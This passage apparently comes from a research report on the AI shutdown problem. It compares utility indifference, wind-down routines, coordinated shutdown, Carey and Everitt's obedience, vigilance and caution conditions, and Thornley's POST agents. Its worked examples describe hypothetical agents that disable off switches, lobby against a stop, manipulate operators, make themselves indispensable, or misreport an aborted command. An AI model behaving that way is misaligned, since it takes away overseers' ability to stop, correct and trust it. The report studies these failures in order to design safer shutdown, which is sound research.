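But a threshold is a crude way to account for harm. Suppose a third method is worth 10 to the school and does damage of 8 if the head teacher stops it. With a 0.2 chance of a stop, its expected value is 6.4, which is less than the 7.2 from the staged method. The agent would still choose it, because the damage is too small to trigger the penalty. Holtman's own agent also ignores some foreseeable harm. It doesn't signal the second assembly line to stop until after the press, so that line builds ten more petrol cars, at a loss of 20. If the damage is large enough to trigger the penalty, though,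 the agent will give up almost anything to avoid it, even if a press is very unlikely.

Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the compensation, so that it would care slightly about what happened after a press. The agent then avoided building an assembly line that couldn't be stopped, but it also lobbied a little for a later press. In the school example, this change would make the staged method worth 8.82 to the agent and the fast method 7.8. The agent would still disable the switch and use the fast method, because doing so would still be worth 9.5. It would use the staged method only if disabling the switch lowered its payoff by more than 1.18.

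## Specifying a safe shutdown goal instead of an instant halt

An agent with causal indifference prepares for a stop only if U_S counts the damage a stop causes. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given, though they call this assumption unrealistic in their fourth footnote.

### What the simplest version contains

Their simplest U_S, with its fixed reward for shutting down, consists of two constants and a predicate, Sh, which is true of any final action that counts as a shutdown. With a₂ for the agent's final action, the function is:

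U_S = c_high if Sh(a₂) is true, and c_low otherwise

The only requirements are that c_high is larger than c_low and that at least one action counts as a shutdown. The programmers have to decide which actions count.

Every action that counts as a shutdown gets the same score. Suppose a crane is holding a steel beam over a street. The agent could cut the power and drop the beam, or lower the beam and then cut the power. If both count as shutdowns, the agent is indifferent between them. The score also doesn't depend on the agent's first action, even if that action left something half finished. And because the agent takes only one action after a button press, the model can't represent a shutdown in several steps.

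Soares and colleagues abandon the simple version of U_S when the agent can build other agents. U_S must then also depend on the first action, because the original hardware may switch off while a successor that ignores shutdown commands keeps running.

Their closing discussion of the problem begins with an agent that runs on a single computer and has hardly interacted with the outside world. It can save its state to disk and turn off the power. The agent with the half-finished building is a much harder case. It can't just abandon its heavy machinery, but if it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must stay active for hours or days.

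They also suspect that any policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials is open to "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a solution that satisfies the wording of a goal but violates its intent. For example, an agent told to leave no fuel on the building site might pour it into the river.

### The least further impact, compared with what?

Arbital describes a fuller goal, in which the agent ends its current tasks when the button is pressed, in the way that minimises their further impact. It then enters a quiescent state, in which it no longer optimises anything and its decisions have little effect. This goal seems to rule out dropping the beam. But the description is a placeholder, followed by "or however you would want the AI to behave", and Arbital treats finding a satisfactory U_S as a separate problem from making the agent switch to it.

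In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt argue that pulling the plug on an advanced system may not be enough. It may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, or useless if the system has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they think, the system would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. They add that researchers have paid little attention to defining shutdown.

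To test Arbital's goal, suppose an agent runs the electricity network of a town supplied by two power lines. Since taking over, the agent has had three battery stations built. It has disconnected one line for repairs and keeps the other below its limit by adjusting the batteries every few minutes. If the agent halts now, the second line will overload and disconnect itself, and 20,000 homes will lose power. Reconnecting the first line takes 40 minutes, after which the control room staff can run the network without the agent.

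To measure impact, we need a baseline, a state of the world with which to compare the result. Let the impact be one point for each thousand homes without power, each disconnected line and each battery station by which the result differs from the baseline. The agent's options then score as follows, and it chooses the lowest score in the column:

| What the agent does after the press | Baseline: the agent had never started | Baseline: the agent freezes now | Baseline: the world at the press |
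|---|---|---|---|
| Halts at once | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| Reconnects the line and hands over | 3 | 22 | 1 |
| Keeps balancing the network on one line | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Reconnects the line, dismantles the batteries and hands over | 0 | 25 | 4 |

The staff want the agent to reconnect the line and hand over, but it doesn't do this under any of the three baselines. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never started, it dismantles three useful battery stations. If the baseline is a world in which the agent freezes now, that world includes the blackout, so preventing the blackout counts as an impact and the agent halts at once. If the baseline is the world at the moment of the press, the agent has to keep that world as it was, so it never stops running the network.

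Arbital's wording refers to the further impact of the agent's current tasks, which suggests another baseline. If the current task is the repair, the natural comparison is with a world in which the agent never began it. In that world both lines would be connected and the batteries would still be there, so reconnecting the line and handing over scores 0. The same baseline is used for h, the loss from stopping. However, this rule would make the construction agent demolish its half-finished building, and if the network agent's task is running the whole network, the rule would again require it to remove the batteries.

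For some tasks, people want everything undone. This suits self-replicating nanomachines better than battery stations. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines an AI that paints a car pink by building such nanomachines. Suspending the AI might not affect the machines it has already made. An abort command should instead make them all quietly destroy themselves, so that the partly executed plan and the abort together have as little impact on the world as possible.

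A baseline closer to Carey and Everitt's ideal would be the world that would result if a competent person took over when the button was pressed. In the example, this person would reconnect the line and keep the batteries. But to use this baseline, the agent has to predict what a competent person would do, which requires a good idea of what people want. Carey and Everitt mention methods that favour small or reversible effects and don't require knowledge of a person's exact values. These might reduce the problem, but dismantling the batteries could be just as reversible as keeping them.

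### Which actions, and for how long?

Even with a suitable baseline, an agent can take too many precautions. Soares and colleagues warn in another footnote against requiring an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Similarly, an agent told to minimise the risk of a blackout might reconnect the line, then inspect it, order a spare part and hire a second crew, lowering the risk slightly each time.

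A more complete U_S would therefore put a price on continuing to act. For example:

U_S = −L − ct − k × [anything still running at time T]

L is the damage left behind, measured against the chosen baseline. The agent loses c for each of the t minutes it remains active, and the term in square brackets is 1 if any of its work is still running at the deadline T and 0 otherwise. The last term alone resembles U_S in *Human Control*, which depends only on whether the agent is off.

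Suppose the blackout has an L of 20, reconnecting the line brings L down to 0, and the deadline is an hour away. With c at 0.1, reconnecting scores −4 and halting at once scores −20, so the agent reconnects. With c at 1, reconnecting scores −40, so the agent halts at once and the blackout continues. The agent switches to halting once c rises above 0.5. The less designers want the agent to do after a press, the higher they can set c.

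But a penalty doesn't determine which actions the agent takes within those 40 minutes. It could reconnect the line itself, or it could frighten a member of staff into doing it faster. Designers could instead list the permitted actions, such as reconnecting the line, sending the staff a report and closing open work orders. Such a list limits misbehavior but also makes the agent less able to deal with anything the designers didn't foresee.

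### Subagents and work already under way

Carey and Everitt count the agent as shut down only when its subagents have shut down as well. For present-day software agents, this is a practical problem. Perez lists six places where someone can halt such an agent, from the model itself down to the power supply, and finds that none of them stops everything:

- If the model stops producing output, other programs may still carry out the instructions it has already issued.
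- If someone blocks one of the agent's tools, the program that runs the agent may retry or use another tool.
- If someone shuts down the server where that program runs, it can start again elsewhere.
- Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that people need to work out what happened, and it doesn't recall messages or payments.

Whether an agent has reached the "safe state" that the EU's AI Act requires depends on where people stopped it and what they preserved at each step. Perez found no legal instrument that specifies the order of these steps.

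*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) documents a small failure of this kind in a harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools. In all three trials, someone stopped the harness while it was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command before completion, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. An agent or person who relied on the report would have cleaned up as if the command had not finished.

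For a proper stop, the paper requires, among other things, that no new tool or model request starts, that the harness withdraws open approval requests, and that helper agents stop and report who stopped them. The model must also receive a true account of the stop afterwards, which this harness did not provide.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, sets out a fuller procedure called coordinated shutdown. Lu designed it for stopping agents during safety tests, when they may have delegated work, scheduled future actions or launched programs that run independently. A controller outside the agent carries it out:

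1. While the agent works, the test environment records every task the agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions for it. The agent can't alter these records.
2. When a stopping condition is met, the controller uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions that could restart the work.
3. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.
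4. An independent verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

The order matters because stopping the agent can trigger other activity. In Lu's example, a program starts a new task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller therefore has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

The procedure also provides a way to tell when a shutdown is complete. Arbital's quiescent state depends on the agent's reasoning, which is hard to observe, and an agent that prefers to continue has a reason to claim that it has finished. Lu's verifier checks for conditions that a simple program can detect. Lu points out that checking a specific safety condition can be much easier than doing the agent's task. For example, a verifier can detect that a scheduled switching order is still active without being able to run an electricity network.

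However, such a check mostly shows that the agent's activity has ended. After an instant halt, the network agent could pass it while 20,000 homes were without power. The network's check would also need conditions about the outside world, such as that both lines are connected and that a named member of staff has accepted control.

### One network under three kinds of stop

These invented figures illustrate the benefit and risk of a wind-down. Suppose again that a blackout does 20 units of damage. A working agent reconnects the line in 40 minutes and does no damage. A faulty agent never reconnects it and does 1 unit of damage per minute while active, and the blackout follows when it stops. If the wind-down has no time limit, the staff lose patience after a day and cut the agent's power.

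| What a press triggers | Cost if the agent works | Cost if it is faulty | Expected cost, 1% chance of a fault | Expected cost, 50% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant halt | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wind-down without a limit | 0 | 1,460 | 14.6 | 730 |
| Wind-down of at most 60 minutes | 0 | 80 | 0.8 | 40 |

If the staff are stopping the agent to install an update, a fault is unlikely and the 60-minute wind-down is by far the best option. If they are stopping it because it has started behaving strangely, the instant halt is best, even though it is certain to cause a blackout. The 60-minute wind-down is better than the instant halt as long as the chance of a fault is below 25 per cent, or below about 1.4 per cent without a limit.

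A tighter limit helps only up to a point. With a 40-minute limit, the chance of a fault can be as high as a third. With a 30-minute limit, even a working agent runs out of time with the line still disconnected, so the wind-down can't do better than an instant halt.

A wind-down can also remove an agent's reason to resist. The agent moving a clinic's appointments to new booking software had an incentive to defer of −1, because an instant halt would cause damage of 30, which the manager overlooked. If pressing the off switch instead gives the agent ten minutes to put the appointments back, and this leaves damage of only 2, the incentive rises to 0.1 × (20 − 2) = 1.8. The agent now lets the manager stop it, even though she still doesn't know about the half-finished move.

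### Leaving a distrusted agent in action

The main objection to a wind-down, shown in the last column of the table, is that the agent keeps acting after people press the stop button, which they often do because they no longer trust it. A wind-down also lets the agent decide what counts as safe, although its judgement may be faulty. An agent that wrongly believes a blackout is coming could use its wind-down to disconnect a hospital.

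In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) wants even an agent whose goal is to be shut down to shut down gracefully and quickly, without influencing the world much. Grace and speed conflict whenever a graceful shutdown takes time.

*ShutdownMod* (2026), a test that inserts shutdown requests into recorded conversations, counts an agent as non-compliant if it postpones the shutdown or proposes another task command or tool call. A network agent that reconnected the line before shutting down would therefore count as non-compliant, as would one that just kept working. The rule is reasonable if nobody has approved a wind-down in advance, because an outside observer then has little basis for telling a careful shutdown from an excuse to keep running.

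Designers can respond by setting the routine before the agent starts work. The agent then has fewer decisions to make after a press, and any departure from the routine is a warning sign. Process plants take a similar approach. Perez describes how their engineers design the shutdown sequence in advance, and how a separate system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the plant towards that state.

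The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, calls for written shutdown scenarios. These should compare the consequences of stopping with the damage that not stopping could cause. They should also cover who carries out the shutdown and how the organisation will make up for the outage. A standard model leaves out the comparison of consequences when it sets h to 0, although under the guideline people make it beforehand instead of leaving it to the agent.

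A fixed routine works even better if the agent doesn't carry it out. Suppose the town has contracts that let it cut power to factories in an emergency, and a simple controller can do this in seconds. The second line then stays below its limit without the agent. Suppose also that the lost production costs 3, whether or not the agent is faulty. A working agent's wind-down costs nothing, but the controller's routine has a lower expected cost than the 60-minute wind-down once the chance of a fault exceeds 3.75 per cent.

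The weakness of a shutdown routine is that it has to fit the situation. A faulty agent may have put the network in a state the designers never considered, and incomplete records can prevent an outside controller from identifying which tasks to cancel. Lu warns that the controller may then have to interrupt unrelated work too. Attackers can also target the controller. Perez recounts how investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

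A time limit is easier to provide, but it offers little protection against an agent that acts quickly. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations, so a limit of 60 minutes, or even one minute, would not help. Combining the limit with reduced permissions would be safer. The network agent could still operate the switches on the disconnected line but could no longer spend money, send instructions to other agents or change its own code.

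The remaining option is a separate hard stop. Perez notes that a machinery standard distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and first bringing the machine to a controlled stop. The controlled stop gives the machine time to stop safely, but the power goes off at the end regardless. Escalators can have both a glide stop, which slows the steps gradually, and an emergency stop, which takes effect at once. For the network, the staff could use the wind-down for updates and the hard stop when they suspect a fault.

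Lu makes a similar distinction. When an agent's unsafe activity requires an immediate stop, the verifier should check what is still running after the shutdown rather than delay it.

With two buttons, though, the agent regains some of its reason to resist. If the clinic's manager uses the hard stop in a fraction q of her presses, the average loss from stopping is 30q + 2(1 − q). The agent defers only if this is below 20, so she must use the hard stop in less than about 64 per cent of her presses. A manager who distrusts the agent or panics may well exceed that.

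The hard stop can also be the worse choice in an emergency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the idea that people can just switch off a dangerous system commonly assumes they can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. This assumption is most plausible for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures for intervening. According to Perez, California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

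All of these routines need a safe state that somebody can reach in time. The network agent could reconnect the line in 40 minutes because the repair was small. If it had sent the line's only transformer away to be rebuilt, neither the agent nor an outside controller could have reconnected the line for weeks. The best available routine would then have left the factories without power until the transformer came back.

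## Requiring that the agent can always be stopped without harm

The network agent could have avoided that outage by keeping the transformer until a spare arrived. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt require this kind of foresight. The off-switch game sets the value of shutdown to zero, whereas they require the agent to act so that shutdown is worth at least zero to the human.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

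Their model has the same order of events as the three-step model. H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and its subagents have shut down. U is the human's utility, and U_off is the utility she would have if the agent shut down. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent is certain to shut down if the human requests it, even in situations where she normally wouldn't.
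- **Vigilance:** if E[U | I] < E[U_off | I], then H = 0, where I is the human's information. She requests shutdown whenever it looks better to her than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves her no worse off than some neutral level.

The agent is partly responsible for keeping the human vigilant. For instance, it must not hide a danger from her. She still counts as vigilant if she requests shutdown more often than necessary, even if she always requests it.

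The definition covers only what the agent does, so testers don't need to know its intentions. But this also means it permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. This agent could meet all three conditions if people were still better off letting it continue.

Caution closes a loophole that obedience and vigilance leave open. Suppose the network agent sends the transformer away, and the town can then keep its lights on only while the agent balances the network. Stopping the agent is worth −200 to the town, while letting it continue is worth −5, because running the agent costs more than it saves. The staff are vigilant, so they leave it on. The agent would obey if they asked it to stop, but they don't ask because it has made itself indispensable, and the town ends up worse off than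 if it had never used the agent.

Commenting on the contest results in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), Carey compared the behaviour that caution rules out to juggling dynamite, which may do no harm until somebody makes the juggler stop.

### Why the three conditions benefit the human

Proposition 6 in *Human Control* states that a shutdown instructable agent is beneficial, which means that the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof divides the situations she might face into two groups, according to what she knows:

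1. In some situations, shutdown looks better to her than continuing. Since she is vigilant, she requests it, and since the agent is obedient, it shuts down. Her utility is then U_off.
2. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, so her expected utility is at least that of U_off whether or not she requests shutdown.

Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off]. This part of the proof needs only obedience and vigilance. Caution comes in at the last step, which adds that E[U_off] ≥ 0:

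E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0

In the transformer example, the first inequality holds because −5 is greater than −200, but the second fails. Without caution, the proof shows only that having the agent is no worse than shutting it down, which is a weak guarantee if shutting it down causes a blackout.

### Where the proofs assume harmless shutdown

Carey and Everitt then ask whether existing methods produce shutdown instructable agents. Their results for utility indifference and causal indifference both have caution as a premise.

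Proposition 16, on utility indifference, has four conditions. The first two are that indifference keeps the human vigilant and that the agent's first decision leaves it able to obey. The third is that the agent assigns some probability to every instruction. The fourth is that E[U_off] ≥ 0 for every policy or, in the paper's words, "caution must come for free". The proof therefore establishes caution in only one sentence.

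This condition is much stronger than caution, because it applies even to policies the agent would never choose. The school moving its pupils' records doesn't meet it. Stopping the fast method partway through does damage of 100, so one available policy is incautious and the proposition doesn't apply.

Proposition 17, on causal indifference, has weaker requirements. Its condition 1 is that, whenever the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, the policies the agent considers best are cautious and keep the human vigilant. The school doesn't meet this condition either, because a causally indifferent agent with the paper's shutdown utility function chooses the fast method. The proposition doesn't provide a way to make the agent choose the staged method.

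Condition 1 can also fail because of vigilance. In a counterexample from the same paper, manipulating the operator improves the agent's score on its normal task. Under both indifference methods, the agent chooses to manipulate him, although neither method gives it a reason to change the chance of a shutdown request. The operator then sometimes fails to request a shutdown he needs, and his expected utility is −1/4.

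Two later papers also assume that shutdown is harmless. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent that always defers in a version of Garber and colleagues' partially observable game. He notes that this agent can still have negative expected value for the human. To rule this out, he assumes a vigilant human and a game that satisfies caution "by design", then applies Proposition 6.

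Caution also has a different meaning in his model, where it is the average off payoff over the possible states of the world, before either player has moved. The agent's policy doesn't affect this average, so a model of this kind can't distinguish the juggler from somebody who leaves the dynamite in its box.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. The authors label certain states "safe", meaning the agent can't leave them. Suppose every policy close enough to the best one reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that near-optimal policies in a sufficiently similar environment then take fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless they can "play dead" by entering a state that only resembles a safe one.

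Gunter and colleagues note that their definition can include caution if only harmless shutdowns count as safe. Designers must then identify for themselves which shutdowns are harmless. Even if the agent eventually reaches a harmless shutdown, stopping it earlier could do harm.

### Control without caution

Even without caution, obedience and vigilance guarantee that a person who controls an agent can change her mind and still have the agent do what she now wants. The researcher Alexander Turner called this property non-obstruction and suggested that it is the underlying reason to want corrigible agents. Michael Dennis then suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

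*Human Control* makes these ideas precise by considering changes to the human's utility function and to how she decides whether to request shutdown. For example, someone who disliked a chatbot might come to like it and stop asking it to shut down. An agent is non-obstructive over a range of such changes if, after each one, letting it run is at least as good for the human as shutting it down.

Theorem 14 states that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. One direction follows from the first inequality in the proof of Proposition 6. For the other, suppose the agent might disobey in some situation. We can then imagine a human for whom disobedience in that situation is so bad that she would have been better off with the agent shut down. The same argument works for a lapse in vigilance.

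This gives an obedient agent an advantage over one that works out for itself when to shut down. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what she says. It still shuts down whenever she needs it to. But if she wants the agent to obey her, its behaviour is worth −1 to her, whereas shutting it down is worth 0.

Theorem 14 leaves out caution because non-obstruction compares the agent with shutdown, however bad shutdown is. Suppose shutdown is worth −200 to the town without its transformer, and the town comes to dislike the agent so much that keeping it on is worth −150. The staff still leave it on. If keeping it on is worth −250, they ask it to stop, it obeys, and they get −200. The agent is non-obstructive in both cases, although it created both of the bad outcomes the town must choose between.

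### What the average conceals

Caution is a condition on an average, so an agent can meet it even though stopping it is sometimes disastrous. Suppose a delivery drone spends 10 per cent of its time above crowds. Stopping it there is worth −50, because it falls, and stopping it at any other moment is worth 6, because of the parcels it has already delivered. At a random moment, a stop is worth:

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 0.4

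The drone therefore counts as cautious. But people don't press buttons at random moments. If they are three times as likely to stop the drone when it is above a crowd, a quarter of all stops happen there, and the average utility of a stop is 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 50 = −8. This doesn't contradict Proposition 6, because the human's expected utility also includes the moments when nobody stops the drone. But an agent can satisfy the definition even if stopping it at the wrong moment usually causes a crash.

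The model has only one shutdown request, but Carey and Everitt note that it can represent one moment in a longer task, with a separate shutdown problem at each step. We could then require caution at every step. The drone fails this requirement if it always crosses the crowd at noon, because the average at noon is −50. But it passes again if it has a 10 per cent chance of being above a crowd at every step, because the average is then 0.4 each time.

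To exclude it in both cases, we would have to require that a stop be harmless given what the agent can observe at that moment. The drone can see the crowd below, so it would have to fly around them. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) keeps the original definition, which uses a single average.

The stricter requirement would also prohibit some useful work, such as heart surgery, where a robot can't avoid moments when an instant halt would kill the patient. If shutdown includes handing over to a standby surgeon, the robot may meet the requirement at every moment. An agent's caution therefore depends partly on the kind of shutdown its designers gave it.

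### Emergencies already under way

The caution requirement also depends on a zero point. *Human Control* treats zero as a neutral level of utility, but someone has to choose that level, and the choice can change which agents meet the requirement.

Suppose a river is flooding a town, and the council calls in an agent to run the pumps. Without pumping, the flood would do 100 units of damage. If the agent is stopped halfway, the damage will be 60. Compared with the town before the flood, stopping the agent is worth −60, so the agent fails the requirement that it can be stopped without harm. No agent could meet this requirement, because some of the damage was done before it arrived.

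The obvious alternative is to compare the outcome with a flood in which nobody called the agent. Stopping the agent is then worth 40, so it passes. But a reckless agent also passes if it reroutes the water so that a stop would bring the damage to 95, even if a safer plan was available. The flood would have done 100 in damage without the agent, so the test allows plans in which a stop would leave nearly that much.

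It's also unclear what would have happened without the agent. If the council would have used its old pumps and kept the damage to 50, stopping the agent halfway is worth −10, so the agent fails the requirement. A person judging the agent would probably ask whether it made stopping more dangerous than necessary. Answering that means comparing the agent's plans, which requires an estimate of how much harm a stop would do under each plan but no zero point.

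### Choosing the best cautious plan

The paper's own algorithm treats obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward for its task among those that satisfy all three. If at least one such policy exists, the agent will be shutdown instructable (Proposition 19), which follows directly from the definition.

In the school example, the algorithm selects the staged method, worth 9, as long as the head teacher is vigilant. It rules out the fast method, worth 10, because that fails caution, and it rules out disabling the switch because that fails obedience. Propositions 16 and 17 couldn't give this result. The agent doesn't need a compensation term or a penalty that somebody has to tune. But if no policy passes, as in the flood example when the dry town is the zero point, the algorithm can't select one.

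Carey and Everitt raise the main objection themselves. Caution and vigilance are defined in terms of the human's true utility function, so an agent must know that function to apply the constraints directly. If designers could give the agent this function, they could tell the agent to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful.

An error in the function the designers give the agent can easily affect the constraint as well as the task. Suppose the school's designers forget to tell the agent that the old records list pupils' allergies, and it concludes that nobody needs them. It then judges that stopping the fast method is harmless, so the fast method passes the caution test, even though the constraint was added to protect against such mistakes.

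*Human Control* suggests that designers could approximate the conditions without knowing exactly what people want. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, or the agent could learn to describe the consequences of its plans. In his thesis, Carey writes that the field still needs a theory of how to ensure vigilance, including how to give an agent an incentive to tell the human everything she needs to know. For caution, he points to safe exploration in his comment on the contest results. This is the problem of letting an agent try things out without doing serious damage, and it is harder when the agent doesn't know what people value.

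### Impact penalties as a substitute

The paper names attainable utility preservation and future-task penalties as substitutes for caution. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, called auxiliary goals. A future-task penalty makes the agent consider tasks it might have to do later, so that it avoids actions that would make them impossible.

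Nayebi extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The agent scores each auxiliary goal from 0 to 1, first by its current beliefs, b, and then by its beliefs after the action, b′. With k auxiliary goals, the penalty is the average change:

penalty = (1/k) × Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Suppose the school's agent has two auxiliary goals, that the old records are readable and that the off switch works. Deleting the records lowers the first score from 1 to 0 and doesn't change the second, so the penalty is 0.5. Copying them changes neither score, so the penalty is 0. A large enough weight on the penalty makes the agent choose the staged method, even though nobody has told it about the allergies. A future-task penalty would work in a similar way, since the agent may later have to look something up in the old records.

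Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that, with suitable weights, the best policy in his one-round game always defers and has an impact penalty of zero. Theorem 2 allows for errors in the agent's learning and planning. The probability that the agent fails to defer, lies or has a non-zero impact penalty is then at most the combined error times a constant that depends on the weights. If the constant were 30 and the combined error 0.001, the bound would be 3 per cent.

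But low impact doesn't imply caution. Nayebi labels the impact term in his agent's utility function "caution", yet he still needs a separate assumption that shutdown is harmless to prove that the agent benefits the human. The following examples, which are original to this report, suggest why a low-impact agent may not be cautious.

Every home has power while the network agent balances the network on one line. If the auxiliary goals are that homes have power and that the off switch works, each adjustment has a penalty of zero, yet stopping the agent would cut power to 20,000 homes. The juggler's tricks are also reversible, as long as he is free to catch the dynamite and put it down. An action is usually reversible only if somebody is there to reverse it, and the agent can't do that after it has been shut down.

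An action can also be irreversible but safe to interrupt. An agent that scatters wildflower seed along a road can't collect it again, but people can stop it at any point without harm. Because the formula counts changes in either direction, an agent that restores power to a home gets the same penalty as one that cuts it off. During the flood, a heavily weighted penalty could keep the agent from using the pumps.

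A penalty based on what people could still do if the agent stopped now would be closer to caution. With the network on one line, the staff couldn't keep the homes supplied on their own, so the network agent would incur a penalty before anyone pressed the button. At the school, the staff couldn't look up an allergy in a half-deleted database. Designers would still have to list the tasks that matter, which requires some knowledge of what people want, but they wouldn't need to know how much each task is worth. Listing "look up a pupil's record" would be enough to penalize the fast method, even if the designers had never thought about allergies.

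## Designs that do not weigh shutdown against the task

Caution requires judging how much a shutdown is worth to people. Some designers try to avoid comparing shutdown with continuing the task. They propose agents that have no preference about when they shut down, that rank obedience above any gain from a task, or whose only goal is to be off.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

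In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why weighing shutdown against the task causes trouble. They apply to more kinds of agent than Soares and colleagues' results on shutdown rewards that are too low or too high. Roughly, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, and will then try to control it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

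The solution is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. If an agent values a short run and a long run exactly equally, the smallest improvement to the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown. But an agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options even after one of them is slightly improved. Thornley's example is a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although she prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

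Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many lives of the same length and none between lives of different lengths. Preference here describes only behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Designers train this pattern by lowering the reward each time the agent repeats a length and preventing it from observing which lengths it chose before.

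Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would not also resist shutdown at random. His reason is that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will be shut down. Each of its options leaves some chance of every length, so it chooses between gambles. He argues that it will then be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, a customer who doesn't care which flavour she gets won't pay to change her chances of getting a particular one.

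In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

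In many choices, neither option is better at every length. For these, Thornley derives a stronger condition from some further assumptions about the agent's preferences. The agent then maximises:

Σ w_l × E[U | shutdown after l steps]

The weights, w_l, are the same for every option. Designers can choose them, but the agent can't change them by acting differently. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment. She still makes long-term plans, but she won't give anything up to live longer.

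### What a neutral agent does about harm

Suppose early shutdown also causes damage of 30, and the agent's preferences count this damage. Both numbers in the early column fall by 30. For an ordinary maximiser, the advantage of resisting rises from 0.6 to 24.6. The neutral agent still gets 1 more by allowing shutdown at each length, so the damage gives it no reason to resist.

Thornley's agent does have a reason to prepare for a stop. The calculations that follow extend his model and are not published results. In the example of the school moving its pupils' records, if a stop partway through has a weight of 0.2, the fast method is worth −12 to the agent and the staged method 7.2, as they were to the plain maximiser. Disabling the switch and using the fast method is worth −12.5, because the agent gives no credit for making a stop less likely. It therefore works in stages and leaves the switch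 alone, like the causally indifferent agent that counts the damage. Thornley draws a similar contrast with the agents of Armstrong and Holtman, which have no reason to prepare.

This depends on what the agent cares about. Thornley says an advantage of his proposal is that the agent allows shutdown almost regardless of its other preferences, even if it cares only about paperclips. But a paperclip maximiser would still use the fast method if it made more paperclips, so POST can make a badly trained agent willing to stop without making the stop safe.

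A neutral agent also does not try to avoid provoking shutdown. In Thornley's example, it can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns $100 more if it stays on for another step. It has a 0.99 chance of staying on if it works legally and a 0.01 chance if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the agent steals because stealing brings in one dollar more whether or not it is shut down.

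This recklessness does more damage when stops are harmful. Suppose the agent moving the clinic's appointments can work in the background or at full speed. Full speed is worth 0.5 more whether or not anyone stops the agent, but it freezes the receptionists' screens and raises the chance of a halt midway from 0.01 to 0.9. If finishing in the background is worth 10 and halting is worth −30, the background option is worth 9.6 to the clinic and full speed is worth −25.5, but the neutral agent chooses full speed for the extra 0.5.

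Thornley answers that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it, for instance to care about the law, and repeat this until its bad habits are gone. That is a good answer when shutdown does little harm. Here, the clinic would learn about the frozen screens from a halt that did damage of 30, and each further halt it learned from could do as much.

The harm can also give a neutral agent a reason to interfere with the switch. Suppose the clinic's manager may stop the agent at noon, and the agent expects a 50% chance that the appointments will be split by then. A noon stop then has an expected value of −15. If the agent can install a lock that disables the switch whenever the appointments are split, any noon stop would be harmless, and its expected value would rise to 0. With a weight of 0.2 on a noon stop, the lock is worth 3 to the agent, provided it doesn't change the value of later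 stops.

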